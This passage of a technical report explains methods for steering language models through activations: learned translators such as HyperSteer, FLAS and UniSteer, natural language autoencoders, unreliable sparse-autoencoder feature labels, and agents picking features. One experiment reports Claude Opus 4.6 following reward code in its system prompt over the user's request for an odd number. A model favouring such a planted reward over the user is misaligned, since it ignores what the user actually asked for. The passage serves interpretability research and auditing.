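Here $s$ is the request and $x$ is the prompt. The training data consist of about 16,000 requests, 72 prompts for each request, and replies that a language model wrote to demonstrate the requested behavior. Training adjusts the hypernetwork, but not Gemma's weights, to make the steered Gemma more likely to produce those replies, so nobody has to supply the correct vector.

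#### Results on unseen requests

The requests and replies come from *AxBench* (2025), the benchmark used in the experiment on topic confounds. Its score is the harmonic mean of a judge model's grades for concept ($C$), instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), each from 0 to 2:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An output with full marks for instruction and fluency but only 1 for the concept scores 1.5. If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so strong expression of the concept can't make up for an unreadable answer, as it could in a weighted sum. The score doesn't measure accuracy.

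Sun and colleagues kept 500 requests out of the hypernetwork's training data. They tested versions of the hypernetwork with different amounts of information about the prompt.

| Method, on unseen requests | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Request given as an ordinary prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, reading the request only | 0.373 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, also reading the prompt's text | 0.480 | 0.760 |
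| HyperSteer, also reading Gemma's activations | 0.608 | 0.934 |

Sun and colleagues describe HyperSteer as performing on par with prompting, which holds for requests it had seen in training. On those, its best version scored 0.742 and 1.091, against 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. Prompting was clearly ahead on new requests, which are what people would give a translator. HyperSteer's scores on new requests kept rising as the training set grew, but each gain of the same size required multiplying the number of training requests.

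The large gap between the HyperSteer rows suggests that using one fixed vector per request works poorly, because the right change depends on what the model is doing when the change is applied. But a vector that depends on the prompt is harder to review. A reviewer who approves the vector for a question about sorting lists still doesn't know what the hypernetwork will produce for the next question.

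*AxBench* also tests label search when the label matches the request word for word, because its concepts are themselves the labels of SAE features. Steering with the matching feature scored 0.151 on the smaller model and 0.191 on the larger one. Even an exact match was therefore a much weaker basis for steering than the learned translators.

Those labels shape HyperSteer too, although it uses no labeled features when it runs. A false label does less direct harm here than in an edit set, because the language model writes the training replies to fit the label's wording, whatever the original feature did. But the labels determine the range of requests the translator is trained on. SAE labels mostly name subjects and textual patterns, such as a programming syntax, and seldom resemble "make callers feel heard without telling them that nothing is wrong". The 500 unseen requests come from the same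 source, so a good score on them is weak evidence that HyperSteer can handle requests like that one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the labels limit the quality of their concepts, and suggest collecting requests from people.

The researchers also found that vectors generated for different requests partly resembled one another, which they attribute to shared templates and sentence structure. Part of each vector may therefore reflect only how the request was phrased, so two people who want the same thing but phrase it differently might get different interventions.

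#### Several small steps instead of one

HyperSteer adds the same vector at every token. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, argue that fixed, single-step changes of this kind are the reason steering has trailed behind prompting. Their system, FLAS, moves each token's activation a short way, looks at where it has arrived, and then works out the next move:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v\!\left(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{N}, c\right)$$

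The learned function $v$ gives the direction and speed of the move, $c$ is the text of the request, $N$ is the number of steps (three in the main experiments) and $T$ sets the total strength. Ordinary steering is the special case in which $v$ always returns the same vector. Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on *AxBench* requests and replies, without a contrast set.

On unseen requests, FLAS scored 1.015 with Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With Gemma 2 9B, it scored 1.113, compared with 1.091 for prompting. The lead shrank from 0.253 to 0.022, mostly because larger models follow written requests better. The 95 percent confidence interval for the smaller model's score extends about 0.05 either way. If the uncertainty is similar for the larger model, a lead of 0.022 could be due to chance. These results don't show how FLAS would compare with prompting on a much larger model.

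When FLAS used one step instead of three, its score on the smaller model fell to 0.837. It also needed a wide range of training requests, and beat the prompting baseline only once it had somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 of them. Its flexibility makes it harder to review, because no steering vector exists until a particular prompt arrives, and the sequence of changes then differs for each token.

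#### Rebuilding an activation to fit a description

UniSteer (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns what activations look like when the text has a given property. Its training data, drawn from about 270,000 examples, pair activations with descriptions such as "Be helpful". UniSteer learns to turn random noise, step by step, into an activation that fits a description. To edit an existing activation, it runs this process partway backward under a description of the current text, then forward again under a description of the desired text. Going further back erases more of the original and allows a stronger change.

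The procedure therefore depends on both the request and a description of the current text. If that description is wrong, the backward pass starts from a false premise, so a careful user has to check it as well as the request.

A single description can include several requirements, which avoids adding together separate directions that interfere with each other. In one example, Shi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 1.5B for a friendly promotional email for a bakery that used the phrases "artisan breads" and "handmade bread" once each. The steered email was friendly and contained both phrases, but average results were more modest. On Qwen2.5 7B, the rate at which outputs satisfied their constraints rose from 10.44 to 13.05 percent with ten constraints per prompt and didn't change with five.

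Scores for personality traits were much higher. On the same model, the average for traits such as sycophancy rose from 5.10 to 81.75 out of 100, though simply using the difference between average activations reached 80.67. Both averages leave out replies with a coherence score of 40 or less, so a method that often ruined the text could still score well. Shi and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and hadn't yet examined long texts, extended conversations or complex reasoning.

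UniSteer can also run in reverse as a classifier. It reconstructs an activation under each of several descriptions and picks the description that gives the closest match. With the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic", it classified 80 to 85 percent of texts correctly, depending on the model. The classifier could be used to check UniSteer's own edits, but the check would not be independent. If UniSteer has learned that reassurance means denying danger, it will classify a falsely comforting activation as reassuring.

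### Editing a description of the model's state

The generators above turn a request into numbers without a readable stage in between. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method, developed at Anthropic, whose intermediate stage is English text. It is mainly meant for reading activations during safety audits, but it can also be used to steer a model.

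A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both built from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and trains the reconstructor to recover activations from them more accurately. This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained both parts on ordinary summaries of text, then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from that starting point. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

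To steer, a person edits the description, passes both the original and the edited version through the reconstructor, and takes the difference. If $e$ is the original description, $e'$ the edited one and $R$ the reconstructor, then

$$\Delta = R(e') - R(e), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The double bars mean the length of a vector. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation. Adding a difference is safer than replacing $h$ with the edited reconstruction, which would discard everything the description failed to capture. The subtraction also reduces the effect of details the verbalizer tends to invent, since a false claim in both versions will largely cancel.

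#### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally finishes with a line about a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit several times. One passage described the text so far as ending in the word "rabbit", which was wrong about the input but right about what was coming.

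The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, and added the resulting direction only at the line break. At sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and one completion compared the man's hunger to "a ferocious mouse". Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that reconstruction may lose part of it.

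"House" and "mouse" were about equally common endings. Someone who had asked only for a mouse would count the "house" endings as misses, but the edited description also contained "house", because the researchers had replaced the alternative rhyme to keep the text consistent. Editing a paragraph takes many such small decisions, and each one adds to the direction.

A second experiment makes it less likely that such edits merely promote the words they contain. The user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized, averaged the direction over five versions of the description, and applied it at one token of the system prompt. This produced odd answers more often than a random direction did, and every answer was still a number.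 Since the words "reward" and "penalty" did not appear in the answers, the edit must have changed something the model used to choose them.

Both experiments were meant to show that the descriptions reflect something real in the model, not to compete with other steering methods. They are also among the few steering results on a large production model. But turning "be more reassuring" into an intervention would require deciding, in every conversation, which tokens to edit and what each description should contain instead. A language model could do that editing, but its interpretation of the request would also need checking.

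The formula divides $\Delta$ by its own length, so $\alpha$ alone determines the size of the push. Changing one minor adjective therefore produces a push of the same size as rewriting the whole description would. If the reconstructor barely responds to the adjective, most of $\Delta$ may be incidental, and the formula still enlarges it to the size set by $\alpha$. A reader of the text wouldn't notice this weakness.

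### Where each route can hide the same mistake

Suppose the helpline's manager types "more reassuring", and the translator takes this to include telling callers that nothing is wrong. That mistake can go unnoticed in a different place on each route.

| Route | What a person can read beforehand | Where the false comfort could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Label search | Labels and values | A feature with the label "comforting language" that also plays down symptoms |
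| Auto Steer | Labels and values, but not the generated examples | Examples that calm callers by denying danger |
| HyperSteer, FLAS | The request | Training replies that treated reassurance as denial |
| UniSteer | The request and the description of the current text | Training texts that paired reassurance with denial |
| Natural language autoencoder | The description before and after editing | Whatever the reconstructor associates with the new wording |

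If Auto Steer's generated examples consistently deny danger, the edit set could include a feature accurately labeled as minimizing problems, and a reviewer would easily see the mistake. Label search is less likely to expose it because the search returns only labels that sound like the request, and "minimizing problems" doesn't sound like reassurance. With label search, the harmful part would have to come from a feature whose label sounds harmless.

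An edited description shows what the editor meant. "The caller is frightened and needs a clear next step" contains no explicit request for denial, but the reconstructor may still have learned to associate calm replies with minor symptoms. The learned generators give the manager no such description to examine, and their training replies are too numerous and too unlike helpline conversations to show whether the intervention encourages denial. Only test conversations that include callers in real danger would reveal the problem.

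Apart from prompts, the interventions that are easiest to read steer worst on *AxBench*. Single SAE features scored below 0.2, while FLAS, whose changes nobody can read in advance, scored above 1. An ordinary prompt, which the manager can read in full, came within 0.022 points of FLAS on the larger model. Finding a translator's hidden errors is therefore worth the trouble only if the translator offers something a written instruction can't, such as resistance to users who try to talk the model out of the requested behavior.

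## Testing whether a feature does what its label says

A reviewer who sees "safety warnings" with a negative value in an edit set can delete that row, but this only helps if the feature really affects safety warnings. The label is weak evidence that it does, because an SAE stores two vectors for every feature. It uses one, $w_f$, to calculate from the activation $h$ how active the feature is:

$$z_f = \sigma(w_f \cdot h + b_f)$$

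Here $b_f$ is an offset and $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. The second vector is the feature's direction, $d_f$, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation. A labeling model reads the texts on which $z_f$ is high, so its description is about what $w_f$ detects. Steering pushes the activation along $d_f$. Training links the two vectors, since $d_f$ has to help rebuild the activations on which the feature is active. But training rewards only accurate rebuilding and a small number of active features, and neither depends on what the later layers do with $d_f$.

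### Labels that failed on neurons

Researchers first ran into this problem with neurons. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Each explanation was scored on how closely GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8.

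They first compared the text that fit each explanation with the text that activated the neuron. On average, neurons activated on 64 percent of the words and phrases that fit their explanations, and only half of the text that activated a neuron fit its explanation. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", activated on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. It also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

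The explanations scored highly despite these errors because GPT-4's score came from ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" and its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but this lowers the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". That is unlikely when the texts come from a large collection, so the explanation will usually get a perfect score.

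The second test changed the neuron's value. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If a neuron explained as "years" represents the year, giving it the value it has in a prompt about another year should change the answer to the year after that one. Huang and colleagues found that even the neurons with the most confident explanations had little or no such effect on the answer. The test is demanding for a single neuron, because if a model spreads the year over many neurons, changing one will barely affect the answer. The researchers also doubted that neurons were the right unit to explain.

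### Describing a feature by its output

The labels of SAE features have a similar weakness, although these features were meant to be a better unit. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but makes the model write about war when turned up. Both descriptions fit because the feature promotes "war" in settings such as a trade war or a bidding war. Someone who searched the labels for "business competition" and turned this feature up could get text about battles.

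Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of describing a feature by what it does to the output. The cheaper one uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the last step of the model, which turns an activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. Applying this step directly to the feature's direction gives

$$\text{token scores} = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_f)$$

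where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling before the last step. A language model then writes a description from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. This takes one matrix multiplication and no text at all, but it skips every layer between the feature and the output. The other method runs those layers. It clamps the feature to a high value on 32 short random texts and records which tokens' logits change most.

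To test a description against the output, the researchers had the model continue openings such as "I think" while they turned up the feature. They did the same with two other features chosen at random, at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions by equal amounts. A judge model then read the description and chose which of the three sets of text matched it, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

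Descriptions based on activating texts were usually better at predicting what activates a feature, and descriptions based on outputs were better at identifying the steered text. The gaps often reached 15 to 30 percent. Combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall, improving on the best single method by 6 to 10 percent in Gemma 2 2B. A description passed the input test if five texts written to fit it activated the feature more, on average, than five neutral texts, so even a partly wrong label could pass.

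### Labels that are true of only part of their subject

A large dictionary can divide one subject among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. The Gemma 2 9B dictionary in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues has at least two features for cats. On a text about twitching whiskers and pouncing on a laser dot, the first reached an activation of 44 and the second 27. On a text about purring and tortoiseshell markings, the first reached only 5 and the second 46. A labeling model could reasonably call both "cats", but an edit set that included only one would miss part of the subject.

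Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one's job, so that the broad feature stays silent on cases it ought to cover. Suppose "animal" and "cat" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text about a cat contains both in equal measure. The SAE could rebuild the activation with both features, each at a value of 1. It could also tilt the cat feature's direction toward the animal direction and use that feature alone:

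$$d_{\text{animal}} + d_{\text{cat}} = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{d_{\text{animal}} + d_{\text{cat}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but training penalizes the total size of the feature values, which is 2 with separate features and about 1.41 with the tilted one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that, for a broad feature and a narrower one within it, increasing absorption lowers the penalty and keeps the reconstruction perfect, as long as the narrower feature sometimes occurs. The penalty that keeps the number of active features small therefore also encourages absorption.

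After full absorption, the feature labeled "animal" is active on dogs and horses but not on cats. Clamping it to zero does nothing to a text about a cat, because it is already zero there. Turning up the cat feature also adds a general animal component that isn't in its label. Similarly, if the helpline applied an edit only when a feature for "worrying symptoms" was active, the edit would not apply to any symptom that a narrower feature had absorbed.

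The texts with the highest activations can't reveal such a gap, because the missing cases are not among them. In one layer, Tan and colleagues' expert reference feature for tax filing reached 33 on a text about itemized deductions but only 0.9 on a text about Form 4868, which is used to request more time to file. More than 17,000 other features were more active on the Form 4868 text. A competing feature reached 47 on both texts. The experiment doesn't show whether absorption caused the gap, but either way "tax filing" would be a misleading label for a feature that barely responds to a request for an extension.

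### Whether the wrong features explain weak steering

SAE features got low steering scores on *AxBench*, which started an argument about whether the fault lies in SAEs or in how people choose features. Averaged over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, the feature whose label matched the request scored 0.165 out of 2, compared with 0.239 for a vector made by subtracting average activations and 0.894 for an ordinary prompt. The researchers chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept, so poor calibration was not the obvious cause of the low score.

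They also tried choosing features without using their labels. Using 144 example texts per concept, they picked the feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher activation than a random text without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This selection raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering, as the steering score fell slightly from 0.165 to 0.157.

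*AxBench* partly attributes the poor results to the labels, which often name particular tokens and miss broader ideas. Arad and colleagues argue that the benchmark steered with the wrong features, and propose two scores for telling the right ones apart. Both use $L$, the 20 tokens a feature promotes most according to the unembedding shortcut. The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature, $T$, that are also in $L$:

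$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, the researchers turn the feature up strongly, run the model once on "In my experience," and look at the next token it predicts. They take the token from $L$ that ranks highest in the prediction and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$, where $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary:

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

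In an invented example, a feature promotes "hair" in a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Without steering, "hair" ranks 2,000th with a probability of 0.00002, so $P$ is about 0.00002. With steering, it ranks first with a probability of 0.8, so $P$ and the output score are both about 0.8. If none of the tokens that most activate the feature are in its list, the input score is 0. The real "hair" feature described earlier had similar scores, 0 for input and 0.808 for output. The "primary" feature, whose steering never worked properly, scored 0.822 for input and 0.000005 for output.

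In the Gemma 2 models, high input scores were typical in the first half of the layers, and high output scores were typical in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both. About 60 percent of the sampled features had output scores below 0.01. Arad and colleagues then repeated the *AxBench* test on Gemma 2 9B and dropped features with low output scores.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
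|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Ordinary prompt, as *AxBench* reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the published scores. Relative to their own rerun, selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They suggest that the rest of the improvement may come from a different sample of instructions or from an unstable judge. The test also has only one feature per concept, so dropping a feature removes its concept from the average. A translator can't drop a request, so it has to find another feature, and the experiment doesn't show that a better one exists. The results do suggest that a translator should report when no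 candidate has a high output score, instead of returning the feature with the best-matching label.

A high output score doesn't guarantee that the label is right, because the calculation doesn't use the label. One Gemma 2 2B feature had "contact" at the top of its token list and scored high enough to count as both an input and an output feature. Steering with it made the model repeat "lenses", as if completing "contact lenses". The score may also work poorly for requests about manner, since a list of 20 tokens can't capture what it means to make a caller feel heard.

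#### Easily explained features and useful ones

More accurate labels might improve steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, looked for this link by training 90 SAEs across three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe a feature, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. The score was the share of correct predictions. They measured steering with the *AxBench* score on 100 features from each SAE.

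Kendall's tau measures how well the two rankings agree. It is the share of SAE pairs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. Across 4,005 pairs, tau was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.159 to 0.419. Leaving ties aside, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The link was strongest (0.54) among SAEs that used about 50 features per token, and it disappeared among those that used several hundred. The comparison is between whole SAEs, so it doesn't directly show how far an accurate label on a single feature can be trusted.

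Wang and colleagues also propose another way to select features. It measures how much turning a feature up changes the model's confidence in its $k$ most likely next tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{steered}} - C_k^{\text{unsteered}}$$

They rank features by the size of $\Delta C_k$, whether positive or negative, divide them into groups and keep the group that steers best.

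| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| By output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| By change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports an average gain of 52.52 percent over the output score, but the mean scores in the table imply smaller gains of 41, 37 and 13 percent. Some of the advantage may also come from keeping whichever group steered best. Even so, the new rule outperformed the output score on all three models. Because the rule doesn't measure meaning, a feature that made the model very confident about the wrong subject would rank just as highly. The rule is therefore useful for discarding features that do nothing, but someone still has to check what the others do.

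Wang and colleagues then tested whether more interpretable SAEs gained more from selection, and found no clear association (tau = −0.069, with an interval that includes zero). They take this to mean that the gap between interpretability and usefulness widens among the best steering features. The result doesn't establish that, because the test measured how much each SAE improved, not how well it steered after selection.

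### One feature, different effects in different contexts

All of these selection methods treat a feature as having one effect. In July 2026, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested that assumption on three SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active, let the later layers run, and recorded how the logits changed each time. If $\Delta_i$ is the change in context $i$, the consistency of the effect over $n$ contexts is

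$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k}\cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

A feature scores 1 if it always pushes the output the same way and about 0 if its effects are unrelated to each other. The score measures how steering changes the output, whereas the contrast-set agreement described earlier compares activations before steering.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of feature. Value-like features relate to stored facts, such as which country a city is in. Pointer-like features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. Ruling out "apple" requires different changes to the logits than ruling out "car", so we shouldn't expect a feature that helps with copying to push the logits in one fixed direction.

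Only 3 of 239 pointer-like features and 25 of the 10,632 value-like features with enough data had a single consistent direction. Value-like features were more orderly than pointer-like ones, with 14 to 36 percent, depending on the SAE, having effects confined to a few directions.

The pointer-like features still affected the model's performance. In one SAE, removing the nine selected for a word-labeling task cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing nine similarly active features chosen at random left average accuracy at 93.6 percent. A feature can therefore have an accurate label and a large effect on behavior but still be a poor way to control the model.

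Reassurance is probably more like an operation than a fact, because the right words depend on the caller's problem. A feature that helps the model suggest a next step could favor "rest" in one conversation and "ambulance" in another, so testing its label on only one kind of message would be misleading. The evidence for this is limited because Hoang and colleagues removed features but did not amplify them, and they studied one layer of a small model. Their method could not assign any pattern to 159 of the 239 pointer-like features, which is weaker than showing that the effects were inconsistent.

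### How well AI agents choose features

If labels are unreliable, an agent could ignore them and run its own experiments, as Goodfire's Silico is meant to do. SAEScientist-Bench, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues, measures how well current models do this. Its 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, including six languages, job postings, weather forecasts and drug dosing, and three of the concepts appear at two layers. For each task, an agent must pick one feature out of 131,072.

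The agent writes its own test texts, up to 64 at a time. A tool either lists the features most active on those texts or measures how active the agent's own candidate features are. The agent can't see feature labels, use the internet or steer the model. Ten agents attempted each task three times, for 600 investigations in total.

#### The three scores

The researchers compared each submitted feature $f$ with an expert's reference feature, using texts the agents had not seen. The rank score measures how prominent the feature is among all the features active on texts about the concept. If $r_f$ is its average position and $r_{\text{exp}}$ the reference feature's, then

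$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}$$

Matching the reference feature gives 100. The activation score measures selectivity. It rescales AUROC so that chance gives 0 and perfect separation gives 100:

$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

The controls include the hard negatives described earlier. For the steering score, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer to 20 unrelated instructions expressed the concept. If $T_f$ is the average rating with the feature, and $T_0$ the average without steering or with a random direction of the same length, whichever is higher, then

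$$\text{Steering} = 25 \times \max(0,\ T_f - T_0)$$

The factor of 25 stretches the four-point scale to 100. The overall score is the plain average of the three.

GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature shows how widely one feature's scores can differ. Its average position was 642.6, against 13 for the reference feature, so its rank score was only 2 × 13 / 655.6, or 3.97 out of 100. An agent that looked only at the most prominent features would have missed it. Yet it separated Portuguese from the controls perfectly and steered slightly better than the reference feature.

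| Score | Best agent | Best agent's score | Reference features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 100 |
| Activation | Kimi K3 | 92.91 | 98.92 |
| Steering | Grok 4.6 | 31.47 | 57.75 |
| Overall | Kimi K3 | 65.82 | 85.56 |

The agents scored close to the reference features at finding a feature that detects a concept, but reached little more than half the reference score at finding one that steers the model. Part of this gap, which Tan and colleagues present as a weakness of the agents, comes from the setup, because agents that can only measure activations cannot learn that a selective feature steers badly.

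The real estate task shows that selectivity can be a poor predictor of steering. The reference feature separated property listings from other texts perfectly but had a steering score of only 39. Several agents chose a feature with a lower AUROC, 0.917, and a steering score of 90. A third feature separated the texts perfectly and scored 94, but 52.5 percent of its steered outputs were broken or incoherent, compared with 32.5 percent for the feature with the lower AUROC.

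#### What the agents got wrong

Some agents designed good experiments but misread the results. Claude Opus 5 tested a candidate Portuguese feature on a passage about a trip to the bakery, in Portuguese and in English translation. The feature scored 3.81 on the Portuguese and 4.50 on the English, which should have ruled it out. The agent submitted it anyway, and its steering score was zero. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake by dismissing its symptom feature's strong response to a medical history without symptoms.

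Other agents tested too narrow a range of texts. Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna all submitted the same Portuguese feature, which did not activate on a sentence about children playing in the rain but reached 4.5 on an English sentence about a warranty. It also failed to steer. In Sol's tests, the feature had scored 34 on a passage about Sunday mornings and 0 on a request for a restaurant table, so an agent that had tried only the first passage would have thought it excellent.

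Agents also passed over good candidates. In 21 of its 60 investigations, Claude Sonnet 5 had the reference feature in its search results but never tested it. Claude Opus 5 tested the reference feature and then chose something else in 27 of its 60 investigations.

Grok 4.6 averaged 31.47 on steering, but repeating the search and keeping its best attempt at each task would have given 46.00. That figure is optimistic because the best attempts were chosen using the final scores. It still suggests an easy way to improve a translator, which is to find several candidate features, steer with each on trial prompts, and keep the one that works.

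#### Limits of the benchmark

The experts checked most of the reference features on the same texts that were later used for scoring, so these features are not a neutral standard, and their selectivity score of 98.92 is probably too high. All the results come from two layers of Gemma 2 9B, and GPT-4o was the only judge of steered text.

The steering score also doesn't measure damage to the output. On the 13 tasks where every agent chose a feature other than the reference at least once, 21 to 32 percent of the outputs steered with those other features were broken, depending on the agent. Outputs steered with these features averaged about 1 on a 0-to-4 scale for how well they still did what the user had asked. A high steering score therefore shows that a feature brings out the concept, but is little evidence that anyone would want to use it.

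### A short label test

A reviewer of an edit set can check a label with four small experiments. Suppose the translator has returned a feature labeled "comforting language" for the helpline.

1. **Activating texts.** List the parts of the subject and write ten new texts for each, such as comfort about a symptom, a sick child, a wait for results and a bereavement. Silence on one part suggests splitting or absorption. Average the few highest token activations in each text, because one word can cause a misleading spike.
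2. **Hard negatives.** For this label, these could include advertisements for comfortable shoes and flat statements that a symptom is harmless.
3. **Output effect.** Steer on varied messages at the strength planned for use, since a label can hold at one strength and fail at another. Ask a judge to match the label to one of three sets of replies, two of them steered with unrelated features.
4. **Random direction.** Repeat the steering with a random vector of the same length. If the replies change just as much in the labeled way, the cause is the disturbance and not the feature.

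The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | Active on at least 9 of 10 texts in three situations, but on only 2 of 10 about bereavement |
| Hard negatives | Active on none of 10 shoe advertisements, but on 8 of 10 flat statements that a symptom is harmless |
| Output effect | The judge picks the right set in 8 of 10 rounds |
| Random direction | Comforting wording in 31 of 40 replies, against 12 with a random direction and 11 without steering |

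The output results look good. A judge guessing at random would get at least eight of ten rounds right only about 0.3 percent of the time, and the random direction hardly changed the replies. The gap on bereavement matters little for a medical helpline. The problem is the hard negatives, which suggest that the feature responds to denials of danger as well as to warmth.

The reviewer should therefore reread the 40 steered replies and count how many tell the caller that nothing is wrong. If 14 do, compared with one when the random direction is used, "plays down symptoms" is a better label, and the reviewer should remove the feature from the edit set. If none do, the feature may detect denial without causing it, and the reviewer can go on to test what else it changes.

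## Why changing one feature disturbs others

A feature can pass every check on its label and still change things nobody asked about, because its direction is rarely the exact direction the request calls for. Take an imaginary model with only two dimensions, where moving along (1, 0) makes replies more reassuring and moving along (0, 1) makes them vaguer about symptoms. Suppose the best available feature points along (0.8, 0.6). A push of 5 adds

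$$5 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) = (4,\ 3)$$

so the model moves 4 units as intended and 3 units toward vagueness. Getting the full 5 units of reassurance takes a push of 6.25, which also adds 3.75 units of vagueness. The ratio is the same at every strength, so in this simple picture a different coefficient can shrink the side effect only by shrinking the intended effect too.

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so a 5-unit push along one includes 3 units perpendicular to the other. In a model with four thousand dimensions, those 3 units could be distributed in many ways. Spread evenly over 900 perpendicular directions, they come to 0.1 in each, which may not matter. But if they all lie along a direction that later layers use to detect urgency, the model's advice could change.

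### What later layers do with the push

How much a stray push matters therefore depends on the layers that come after it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives the standard first-order approximation. Let $u_j$ be the value of some feature $j$ at a later layer, and let $\phi_j(h)$ be the function that computes it from the activation $h$ at the steered layer. Adding $\alpha d_f$ changes it by

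$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(h) \cdot d_f$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ is the direction in which a small change to $h$ raises the later feature $j$ fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase. Adding a direction to $h$ changes the feature a lot if that direction lines up with the gradient and hardly at all if the two are perpendicular.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose a later feature for advice to stay at home has the gradient (0.5, 1). The push of (4, 3) raises it by 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5. Three of the five units come from the stray part of the push, and a better direction would remove them. The other two come from the intended part, because the model has learned to connect reassurance with staying at home. Searching the dictionary for a cleaner feature can't remove those two, since even a perfect reassurance direction would disturb this feature.

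The same formula applies to the output, with one gradient for each token in the vocabulary instead of one for each later feature. The gradients depend on $h$, so they differ between texts, which may explain why Hoang and colleagues found inconsistent effects when they removed features.

The approximation holds for small pushes, but steering often uses large ones. A later feature just below its activation threshold has a gradient of zero, so the formula predicts no change, yet a big enough push switches it on. In a more extreme case, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) presents a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. It also presents two vectors that each steer toward their own task but produce an unrelated third behavior when added together. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so they show that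 such behavior is possible in ordinary language models but are little evidence of how often an SAE feature behaves that way. Still, testing at a low strength can't rule out side effects at a higher one.

### Crowded dictionaries and features that fire together

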